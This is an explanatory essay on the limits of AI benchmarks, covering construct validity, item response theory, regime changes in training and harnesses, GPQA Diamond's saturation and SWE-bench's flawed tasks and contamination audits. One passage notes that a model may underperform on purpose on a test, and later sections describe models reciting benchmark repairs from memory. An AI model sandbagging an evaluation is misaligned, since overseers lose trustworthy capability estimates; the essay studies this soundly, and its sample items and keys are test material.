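# What GPQA, SWE-bench, ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam can and cannot show about future AI capabilities

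## What a benchmark score shows, and what a change of regime is

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Four benchmarks are often cited in arguments about current and future AI capabilities. GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. In SWE-bench, the task is to fix a fault in real software. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles whose rules the solver must work out from a few examples. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert questions that its makers kept because the models available at the time failed them. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and forecasters, investors and governments use the scores to reason about work that no benchmark covers and systems that don't exist yet.

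Benchmarking grew out of disappointment with early AI researchers, who promised machine translation or object recognition within months or years and did not come close to either. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how DARPA, the US military's research agency and one of the field's main funders, adopted a more modest arrangement in the late 1980s: a narrow problem, public data for building a solution, and scoring on data the builders had not seen. This let the agency check small claims instead of paying for large ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that researchers have since returned to large claims about general ability, now with benchmark scores as evidence.

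One claim is that benchmark scores predict future capabilities well while developers build and use systems in much the same way, and badly once that changes. Testing this claim requires knowing what a score measures and what would count as a change.

### From answers to a score

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, an older mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the key. Each item earns a mark, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the score is the average:

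score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

Here n is the number of items and mᵢ is the mark on item i. The average doesn't show how an answer went wrong. A misread question, an arithmetic slip in the last line and a wrong guess all score zero. A model can also score zero for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested, such as failing to put its answer in the required format. About a fifth of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require a set format.

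The items are also only a sample of those that the makers could have chosen. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together are sufficient for generalizing a score from the sample to the rest of the pool. The system must be independent of the test items, which rules out contamination (test questions or their answers in a model's training data). The items must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. With 200 such items, for example, a score of 80% has a standard error of a little under 3 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 74% to 86%. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

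### From a score to an ability

People mostly use a benchmark score to draw conclusions about more than the pool of items. Suppose a system answers 80% of a set of school mathematics problems and a company wants to sell it as a tutor. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, the company has to assume that the system would do about as well on fresh problems of the same sort (generalisation), that it would do well on other mathematics tests (extrapolation), that it can reason mathematically in some general sense (conceptualisation), and that this makes it a good tutor (decision). Each of these steps rests on its own conditions, and evidence for an earlier step doesn't support a later one. For example, a system may reason very well about fractions but be a poor tutor because it gives pupils the answer too soon.

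ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark at the centre of the deep learning boom of the 2010s, is an example of a step that holds in part. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but ranked in the same order. Later comparisons with other image collections gave similar results. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are decent evidence of which model classifies images better, but poor evidence of how often a given model will be right on other images.

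These steps concern construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as intelligence directly and have to rely on tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Evidence for construct validity includes whether the items cover all the important parts of the ability, whether scores correlate more closely with scores on similar tests than with scores on dissimilar ones, and whether they predict later performance in real settings.

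Bean and colleagues give an example of how validity can fail without anyone making a mistake. The AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses AIME problems inherits those numbers. Language models are weaker at arithmetic with large numbers, so a high score would not predict how well a model does on similar problems with larger numbers. The easy numbers were sensible for students working by hand, and they are a defect only when someone uses the score to measure a model's mathematical skill.

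Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the papers they reviewed offered some evidence of construct validity, and that fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Even careful testing may not give a clear answer. Zhu applied two accepted validity tests to four benchmarks that imitate paid work. By the first test, the four do not share anything that the other eight benchmarks on the same leaderboard lack. The second test compared predicting each model's scores on the four from several abilities with predicting them from a single overall index. Using several abilities worked modestly better under the statistical methods that fitted best, but worse under others.

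### Ability, difficulty and the shape of the curve

Scores also mislead about distance. An average of marks runs from 0% to 100%, and there is no reason why ten points near the top should represent as much improvement as ten points in the middle. Item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing, deals with this by estimating each system's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Its common two-parameter form is

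P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a system answers an item correctly. θ (theta) is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises as ability passes the difficulty. The exponential function, exp(x), is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

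Take a test on which every item has a = 1 and b = 0. The expected score is then simply P.

| Ability θ | Expected score | Wrong answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 |
| 2 | 88% | 119 |
| 3 | 95% | 47 |
| 5 | 99% | 7 |

A rise in ability from 0 to 2 lifts the score by 38 points, while an equal rise from 3 to 5 lifts it by about 4. Both gains multiply the odds of a right answer by e², or about 7.4. If ability grew at a steady pace, a plot of the scores alone would show rapid progress followed by a stall. With a = 2, the score climbs more abruptly, reaching 88% at an ability of 1.

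Researchers fit the abilities and the item parameters together from a large table of scores. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) did this with 4,605 scores for 782 models, treating each whole benchmark as one item. Such a scale has no natural zero or unit, so Zhu fixed both by setting a = 1 and b = 0 for GPQA Diamond, the most used part of GPQA. A model with zero ability on this scale is therefore expected to score about half on that test.

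The statistical model turns scores into distances by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of this one shape. Zhu's own audit found that six of the ten older benchmarks used to place early and recent AI models on a common scale looked suspect. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the AI models (the old and new rankings correlated at 0.998), but it did change the spacing between them, which anyone extending a trend line into the future relies on. The estimated link between a model's ability and its price fell by about half under two of Zhu's three statistical treatments, and by about a quarter under the third.

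### What a success proves and what a failure proves

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition of a capability as something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". Under this definition, a success sets a lower bound on the system's ability, but a failure may come from a lack of ability or from something else that went wrong in the attempt.

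Treating a score as a lower bound on capability also needs some care, because a right answer on a four-option question may be a guess, and a memorised answer shows only recall. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent, a model that acts over many steps with tools, build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, which it needed because it forgot where certain credentials were stored. This is strong evidence that agents can do such work, or very nearly, but since the researchers ran the experiment only once, it is weak evidence of how often agents would succeed.

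An agent can fail a benchmark task because of an incidental problem. Kapoor and colleagues mention agents that meet a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out machines), hit a limit on the number of requests, or get stuck on a badly made button. Nobody steps in to clear such obstacles in a benchmark of several hundred tasks, so each one counts against the system. Kapoor and colleagues propose running a few long tasks with generous budgets and human help for incidental problems, to find the best an agent can do. They call this best case an "upper bound", but it is still a lower bound in the more usual sense, because somebody else might get more out of the same model.

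An upper bound in that usual sense is evidence that a system can do no more than a certain amount. A failure provides this evidence only if the testers ran the system as well as it could be run, which is hard to do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that when developers test their own models, the result reflects the prompts, software and budget they happened to use, and an outsider with a better set-up or more computing power can exceed it. A model may also underperform on purpose, in which case it did not "try" in the sense of the definition.

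The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 shows how hard it is to establish an upper bound in the social sciences. Sociologists invited researchers to predict how the lives of American 15-year-olds had turned out, using surveys that had followed their families since the children's birth. The 160 submissions used many methods, and all predicted poorly. The best score for household hardship was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that this would show life outcomes to be unpredictable only if the methods were diverse enough, the data plentiful enough and the relevant facts on record. The methods were arguably diverse enough, but the data covered 4,242 families, few for a survey with nearly 13,000 variables. Later interviews also revealed influences that the surveys had missed, such as one child's strong network of support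 outside her immediate family. The results therefore better support the narrower conclusion that prediction will probably stay poor with the kind of data researchers usually have.

Upper bounds also fail when a test runs out of hard items. In the formula above, P reaches 100% only as θ grows without limit, so a perfect score is compatible with any ability above a fairly high level. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled humans need for the tasks that a system completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI reported a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks and failed too few for METR to pin down the top of the range. This matters in practice because AI companies frame their safety policies around upper bounds, as the essay *We're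 actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out.

Readers of published tests often cannot tell how hard the testers tried. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined thousands of academic papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine and law. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer, only 21.2% disclosed whether the reasoning was switched on. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. They argue that without an account of how the model was run, a claim about its capabilities is really a claim about one test configuration.

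### Regimes and changes of regime

A test's construct validity depends on how the test is used, so it can disappear even if the test doesn't change. Here, a "regime" is the set of conditions under which researchers found that a score correlates with other abilities: how developers train the systems, how people run them, and what kind of task they set. A regime change occurs when those conditions change so much that the correlation may no longer hold.

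The first change of regime is in training. Developers used to train language models mainly to predict text. For reasoning models, they added long rounds of trial and reward on problems whose answers a computer can check, and these problems closely resemble benchmark items. A teacher can estimate how widely a child reads from a quiz on forty unusual words, but if a tutor has drilled the child on those words, a high mark mostly reflects the drilling. Kapoor and colleagues observe that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for, and that leading platforms for testing agents are now also used to train them.

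The same system can be run in different ways. A student who fails a closed-book exam may pass it with a week at home and a library. Likewise, a language model may answer immediately using only what it learned in training, or it may work inside a harness, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and rules for retrying. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR in which the set-up made more difference than the model version on certain agent tasks.

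A score on one kind of task may not predict performance on another, just as a runner's time over 100 metres is a useful guide to their time over 200 but a very poor one to their marathon time. In AI, the equivalent of going from a sprint to a marathon is going from short programming exercises to something like the App Store experiment, where the agent also had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and wait for a reviewer. The researchers report that programming accounted for $25 of the roughly $1,000 bill, and that nearly all the rest was spent checking whether the review was finished.

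In practice these changes happen together. Reasoning models are trained differently from their predecessors and produce more text for each answer, and people soon gave them longer tasks.

Item response theory can describe the damage more exactly. It assumes that an item has the same difficulty and discrimination for every system. If an item is easier for new systems than it was for old systems of equal ability, the assumption has failed, and the same score no longer indicates the same ability. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu tested for it by grouping models by year of release, and found it in six of the nine benchmarks that could be tested, the same six that came under suspicion above. Contamination would produce this pattern, but a new style of training could too, and models from different years differ in many other respects, so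 the test can detect a change without identifying its cause.

There is no agreed line between a large improvement and a regime change. Developers change training and tools with every release, mostly in small ways. One can accurately describe reasoning models as a new kind of system, or as the old kind with more training and more time to answer. If people speak of a regime change only after a forecast has failed, the claim that forecasts hold within a regime becomes true by definition. A fair test has to identify the change from the training, the way the model is run or the task, before anyone checks the forecasts.

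### Two strengths of the claim

The claim that scores predict badly after a regime change has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, old scores provide no information about the new situation, so a forecaster who ignored them would do no worse. In the weak version, they are less informative than before, and nobody knows in advance whether forecasts based on them will be too high or too low.

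The strong version is false if the old scores still predict better than a guess after the change, for instance because they continue to rank systems in roughly the right order, as ImageNet's scores did on new pictures. The weak version could still be true in that case. It would be doubtful if predictions stayed about as accurate as before, or if the errors always ran in the same direction, because a forecaster could then correct for them.

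Benchmark scores can be too high or too low. Training on problems that resemble the test raises scores above the ability they are meant to measure. Tight budgets, missing tools and obstacles such as CAPTCHAs lower them below it, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that a single benchmark can have both problems at once. Scores that are too low by the same amount for two models are tolerable for a buyer choosing between them, but not for an official deciding whether a model is too weak to help with a cyberattack.

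## GPQA: multiple-choice questions in graduate science

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which David Rein and seven colleagues released at the end of 2023. "Google-proof" means that a clever outsider can't find the answer by searching the web. Experts in each field wrote the questions. To check that they were Google-proof, the makers gave them to other experts in the same field and to skilled people from other fields who could use the web freely. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the outsiders spent an average of over half an hour per question and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The experts got 65% right, or 74% after discounting slips they recognised afterwards.

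Nearly all the scores that developers quote today come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the independent testing company Vals AI, a question qualified if both experts answered it correctly and at most one of three outsiders did. A question also qualified if one expert answered correctly and the other made a demonstrable mistake.

Published figures for how well human experts do on Diamond disagree. OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the questions for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), and they scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a public library of AI tests, gives 69.7% but credits it to the benchmark's own paper. The makers' figure is about 81%. That figure is biased upwards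 because the same experts' answers decided which questions went into Diamond. It is below 100% only because Diamond includes some questions that one of the two experts got wrong. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, from Artificial Analysis, another independent testing company, gives 65%, which is the experts' score on the whole collection, not just Diamond.

### A sample question

Inspect Evals and Vals AI illustrate GPQA with the same question. Two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. Which energy difference would let a physicist tell them apart clearly: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts (eV)?

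The solver has to know that a short-lived state does not have a perfectly sharp energy. Its energy is spread over a width of roughly

ΔE ≈ ħ / τ

where τ (tau) is the lifetime and ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV·s. The width is therefore about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ eV for the first state and a tenth of that for the second. The gap has to be clearly larger than the two widths together, about 7 × 10⁻⁷ eV, and only 10⁻⁴ eV is.

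Someone who doesn't know this relation, and so has no obvious way to get from a lifetime to an energy, can still find the answer by comparing the options. A large gap is always easier to see than a small one, so if exactly one option is right, it must be the largest. This method wouldn't work if the question had no options.

Other questions take more work. A chemist commenting on a post about GPQA in the newsletter From the New World doubted that most organic chemists with a PhD would reach the answer to question 16 without writing out all the mirror-image forms of the products.

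The testing software has to find the chosen letter in the model's text. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives no mark for an answer in the wrong format, so a model that formats its answers badly can score lower than random guessing would.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 96.0% for its newest model in the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The table shows some earlier scores. The figures come from different testers, so small differences between rows mean little.

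| Date | Model | Score | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 50.3% | Vals AI |
| September 2024 | o1 | 77.3% | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 85.6% | Vals AI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | Vals AI |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% | Vals AI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | OpenAI |

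Guessing inflated the early scores. If a model solves a fraction k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. GPT-4's 39% then corresponds to solving about 19% of the questions, and GPT-6 Astra's 96% to solving about 95%.

The largest single gain in the table came with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. By OpenAI's figures, scores rose from GPT-4o's 59.5% to 92.8% in physics and from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. OpenAI announced that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on this benchmark. It beat the experts OpenAI recruited, who scored about 70%, but not the 81% that GPQA's makers reported for experts. GPT-5 passed both expert scores a year later.

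Turning reasoning on or off can change a model's score substantially. In Vals AI's tests, xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored 85.4% with reasoning and 62.1% without, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.9% with reasoning and 79.6% without. GPT-5.1 scored 86.6% in Vals AI's test but 65.2% in one by Inspect Evals in December 2025. The reasoning setting probably explains most of that gap, since GPT-5.1's Inspect Evals run took two minutes, while Gemini 3 Pro's took 70.

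GPQA remained useful for longer than some mathematics benchmarks, on which reasoning models scored near the top almost at once. By May 2026, though, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) was calling it "clearly saturated", meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum and to each other for the benchmark to distinguish them. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the company's methods, lists it among "legacy" tests. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) assessed the model's scientific ability on two newer tests, one of research tasks done on a computer and one of physics reasoning.

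### How much the last few points mean

Each question on a 198-question test is worth about half a percentage point. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/198), which is about 1.5 points for a score of 95%. If two models both score about 95% and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.2 points, so a two-point lead is less than one standard error.

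Two models answering the same questions do not make independent errors, however, so it is better to compare them only on the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. A lead of two points is four questions. The lead is strongest as evidence if the models differ on only those four, all of which the leader got right. But if two equally good models differ on four questions, one of them will get all four right one time in eight, so even then the lead is weak evidence that one model is better. The six models in OpenAI's September table score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a spread of about seven questions.

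Repeating the test reduces a different kind of noise, the chance variation in a model's answers. By default, Inspect Evals asks the model each question four times and averages the scores, but this doesn't add any questions to the test.

Some answers marked wrong may be right. In the whole collection, 26% of the experts' answers disagreed with the key even after allowing for the experts' slips, so up to about a quarter of those questions may be flawed. The selection for Diamond should have removed most of the flawed questions, although two experts can still agree with a wrong key by luck or for the wrong reason.

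Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong keys using only the models' answers. They extended the item response formula with a floor and a ceiling for each question:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and a its discrimination. The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak model chooses the keyed answer, and the ceiling, d, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong one does. For a sound question, d should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models will choose the keyed answer less often, and a curve with d = 0 will fit better than one with d = 1. Land and Bikel compared the two fits for every question, using the answers of 114 models.

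The audit flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions that it could fit. No subject expert has ruled on these six. On the other benchmarks in the audit, a language model reviewed the flagged items and classified about four in five as mislabelled or lacking a clear best answer. A flag can be a false alarm, because a sound question may produce the same pattern as a flawed one if it is too hard for all current models or misleads the strongest ones.

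If all six keys are wrong, a system that always gave the truly correct answer would score 192 out of 198, or 97.0%. GPT-6 Astra's 96.0% is 190, only two fewer. A model that scored above 97.0% would have to match at least one wrong key, whether by luck, by having seen the key in training, or by working out what the question's author meant. People can work out an author's meaning too. One quantum physics question in GPQA misuses a technical term and contains a wrong coefficient, yet physicists could still find the intended answer by elimination. At scores this high, further gains may therefore reflect skill at guessing an author's intentions more than knowledge of science.

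### Do developers report honest scores?

Developers run the tests themselves and have an interest in high scores, so Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs for one leading model from each of eight developers. OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the largest drop, from a published 69.8% to 67% in Epoch's run. Mistral Large's published score, which came from an outside evaluator and had Mistral's endorsement, was 2.7 points lower than Epoch's. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

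The comparison is good evidence against large exaggeration, but it can't reliably detect small amounts. Epoch's scores had standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so a developer would have had to overstate its result by about 4 to 6 points to stand out. Six of the seven developer-reported scores were higher than Epoch's, and the seven averaged about one point higher. The difference could be due to chance or to developers habitually publishing the best of several runs.

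Asking a model each question many times and counting only its most common answer can inflate its score. According to OpenAI, doing this 64 times raised GPT-4o's score from 50.6% to 56.1%, roughly the smallest gain that Epoch's comparison could have detected. The same procedure added less than a point to o1's score, so a developer would gain little by hiding its use.

The comparison also can't detect contamination, because Epoch and the developers used the same public GPQA questions. If the answers were in a model's training data, both scores would be too high.

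### The "PhD-level science" reading

OpenAI said that o1 was better than a PhD at "solving some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve", but not more capable than a PhD in every respect. That claim is narrower than saying a model is capable of PhD-level science, which is how people often describe models that do well on GPQA Diamond.

Researchers have to find a problem worth working on, plan and run experiments, and decide whether they can trust the result. In GPQA, someone else has chosen the problem, supplied the facts and listed the right answer among the choices. GPQA doesn't test whether a model can detect a faulty instrument or recognize that a surprising result is an error. Epoch AI describes GPQA and similar tests as sets of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within hours. A research project may take years, and other scientists may disagree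 about whether it succeeded.

The post at From the New World argues that GPQA measures highly specific expertise, because its makers chose questions that bright outsiders could not answer, and that companies are wrong to advertise it as a test of reasoning. The selection does favour questions that need specialist knowledge, but such questions may need reasoning as well, and Vals AI's results suggest that many do. Claude Opus 4.5 scored six points higher when it reasoned at length before answering, even though it had no access to new facts. The gain was large in physics and small in biology, which suggests that the mix of knowledge and reasoning differs by subject.

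Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, thinks critics overstate the gap between GPQA and reality. On Epoch AI's podcast, he said he was fairly sure that models with high scores also do well on similar questions outside the test, unless developers have trained them on the test itself. On his reading, a high score means the model can solve a self-contained graduate-level science problem, but GPQA was never designed to measure how much this helps a working scientist.

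His colleague Tom Adamczewski was less comfortable with this. He said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer such questions, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy and society than had appeared by the time models scored around 50%. He also pointed out that nobody can say exactly which tasks count as similar. Burnham replied that the investment and revenue that followed were large effects too, even if people had been wrong about their form and timing.

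Andrew White is a chemist at FutureHouse, a non-profit that applies AI to molecular biology. In the report quoted by Human Progress, he said that chatbots had disappointed observers by hardly improving at scientific tasks in the year and a half after GPT-4, and that the o1 models changed this. This is one person's impression, but it fits the GPQA scores, which rose by about 11 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and by about 27 from GPT-4o to o1.

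Results on longer tasks show that a high GPQA score is now a poor guide to how well a model does research work. Terminal-Bench Science has models carry out 70 scientist-written research workflows on a computer and tests the results automatically. In OpenAI's September 2026 table, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both score 93.7% on GPQA Diamond, but 52.6% and 30.0% on Terminal-Bench Science. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 94.6% on GPQA but only 22.4% on the research tasks. With 70 tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two Claude models is about 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain their 22.6-point gap. However, all three models are near the top of GPQA's scale, where scores have little room to differ. A comparison over the whole range of scores, from GPT-4's upwards, could well show a strong relationship between the two benchmarks.

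## SWE-bench: repairing faults in real software

SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 programming tasks drawn from the public records of real software projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced it in *SWE-bench* (2023) because most programming tests at the time asked for only a few self-contained lines of code. In each task, a user has reported a fault or requested a new feature, and the model has to change a large existing program to deal with it. The model must write its own solution instead of choosing from a list of answers, as it would in GPQA, and it succeeds if the changed program passes tests it never sees. Two successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, have largely replaced the original set.

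### From a fault report to a verdict

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function kernS, which turns text into a formula, crashes on "(2*x)/(x-1)". According to the error message, the function tried to use a variable called kern before giving it a value.

The model receives this report and a copy of SymPy's code from just before the repair. It has to find the function, work out why kern has no value in this case, and submit a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. The testing software applies the patch and runs two groups of hidden tests. Tests in the first group failed before the human repair and passed after it. One of them gives kernS the text from the report and checks that the result equals 2x/(x − 1). Tests in the second group passed both before and after the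 repair, so they catch patches that break something else. A patch gets credit only if it passes every test in both groups.

A patch can be nearly right and still fail. Jimenez and colleagues describe a task from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation. Sphinx formatted one kind of list wrongly when a certain setting was on. The model found the right function, but its patch made Sphinx behave as if the setting were always on. The patch failed a hidden test that ran Sphinx with the setting off.

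### Where the tasks come from

Jimenez and colleagues took these tasks and tests from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users report faults there as "issues", and programmers propose changes as "pull requests", which a project's maintainers merge into the main program if they approve. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass. The average program in the set has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human repair adds or removes about 33.

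This method produces realistic tasks with little effort, but it has two weaknesses. Programmers wrote the tests to check one particular repair, often after a long discussion, not to grade other solutions. The repairs are also public, so AI developers may have trained their models on them.

Anthropic's Claude 2 had the best score in 2023, at 1.96%. A search program picked files that shared words with the report, and the model wrote its patch in one go, without being able to explore the code or run anything. Its score rose to 4.8% when it was instead given the files that the human repair had changed.

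Later harnesses let models search the code, edit it and run it. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4's score on a smaller, easier version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based harness to 28.3% with a better one, a tenfold difference with no change in training or tasks.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI suspected that many of the original tasks were unfair. In one, a user of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, noticed that a function ignored its "copy" option and asked whether he was missing something. A patch passed only if it made the program warn that the option was obsolete, in the exact words the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the model wasn't given.

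OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers judged each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the Verified tasks but 16% of the original set. Some of the increase came from easier tasks, since the developers estimated that fewer than 10% of the Verified tasks would take an engineer over an hour, compared with about 22% of the original ones. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones, and that the original benchmark had understated GPT-4o's ability.

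### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified still contained many small tasks. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) report in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need changes to only one or two lines. Their own benchmark, built at the data company Scale AI, excludes small repairs. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and the human solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files.

SWE-bench Pro is also designed to prevent contamination. Its 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences place strict conditions on reuse, which was meant to discourage AI developers from training on the code. Another 858 tasks are kept private, and the last 276 come from the private code of start-ups.

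To make the tests fairer, Deng and colleagues added written requirements to each task and, where needed, the function names the tests require. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, which they attribute to tests that reject valid alternative solutions. However, software engineers also have to work out what vague requests mean, and the additions leave the model with less of that work to do.

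### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The most recent figures come from *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by the AI vendor Morph that lists three competing records for September 2026. The highest is second-hand, taken from a collection of vendors' scores, so it warrants some caution.

| Date | Test | Model | Score | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Original set | Claude 2 | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
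| August 2024 | Verified | GPT-4o | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Verified | Best reported | 80.9% | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Pro, public tasks | GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 23.3% | Deng and colleagues |
| By July 2026 | Pro, public tasks | Best reported | 80.3% | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Pro, public tasks, vendors' scores | Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.9% | Morph |
| September 2026 | Pro, public tasks, Scale AI's standard run | Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | Morph |
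| September 2026 | Pro, start-ups' private code | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.5% | Morph |

Models clearly became much better at these tasks, but the table mixes different task sets and ways of running the models. The score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and part of that rise probably reflects the conditions of the first test. GPT-5 scored 23.3% with a cost limit of $2, presumably per task. At a higher reasoning setting, it scored 25.9% with that limit and 41.8% in Deng and colleagues' main results, for which they mention no limit. Spending more money on the same model could therefore account for about 16 of the 57 points.

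### The February 2026 audit of Verified

The best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks were at fault for the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found that at least 82 of these tasks (59.4%) had flaws in the tests or description that made them extremely hard or impossible to pass.

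Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the whole benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. OpenAI did not audit 362 of the benchmark's tasks. o3 solved those regularly, so few of them can have tests that are impossible to pass, but some may have tests that let faulty patches through.

In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests require details that don't matter. One of these tasks comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. A user wanted the diagrams to include information about data types. The original programmer wrote a helper function called get_annotation, and the tests load it by name. The user's report doesn't mention this name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

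In another 26 tasks, the tests check for things that the description leaves out. One pull request in SymPy fixed three faults in a function, but the SWE-bench task describes only one. The tests cover all three, so models often repaired the described fault and still failed. The remaining seven flawed tasks had various other problems.

If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks and all the others were sound, a perfect system would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Progress on Verified could therefore look slow even if models were still improving quickly.

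However, some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. One, from the web framework Django, required a new option called edit_only, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1.

To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each Verified task, changing its approach over 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the human repair, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models being questioned reproduced some original repairs or task descriptions from memory.

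The published evidence of contamination varies in strength. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number and recited both the fault and the repair, which is very strong evidence. GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django shouldn't query its database when a username is missing. Its answer also covered a missing password, as the real repair did, but a careful programmer might have added that without seeing the repair. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word several lines that the repair had deleted from Astropy, an astronomy library. The model could have learned them from the old version of Astropy without ever seeing the repair, and it would receive that old code as part of the task anyway.

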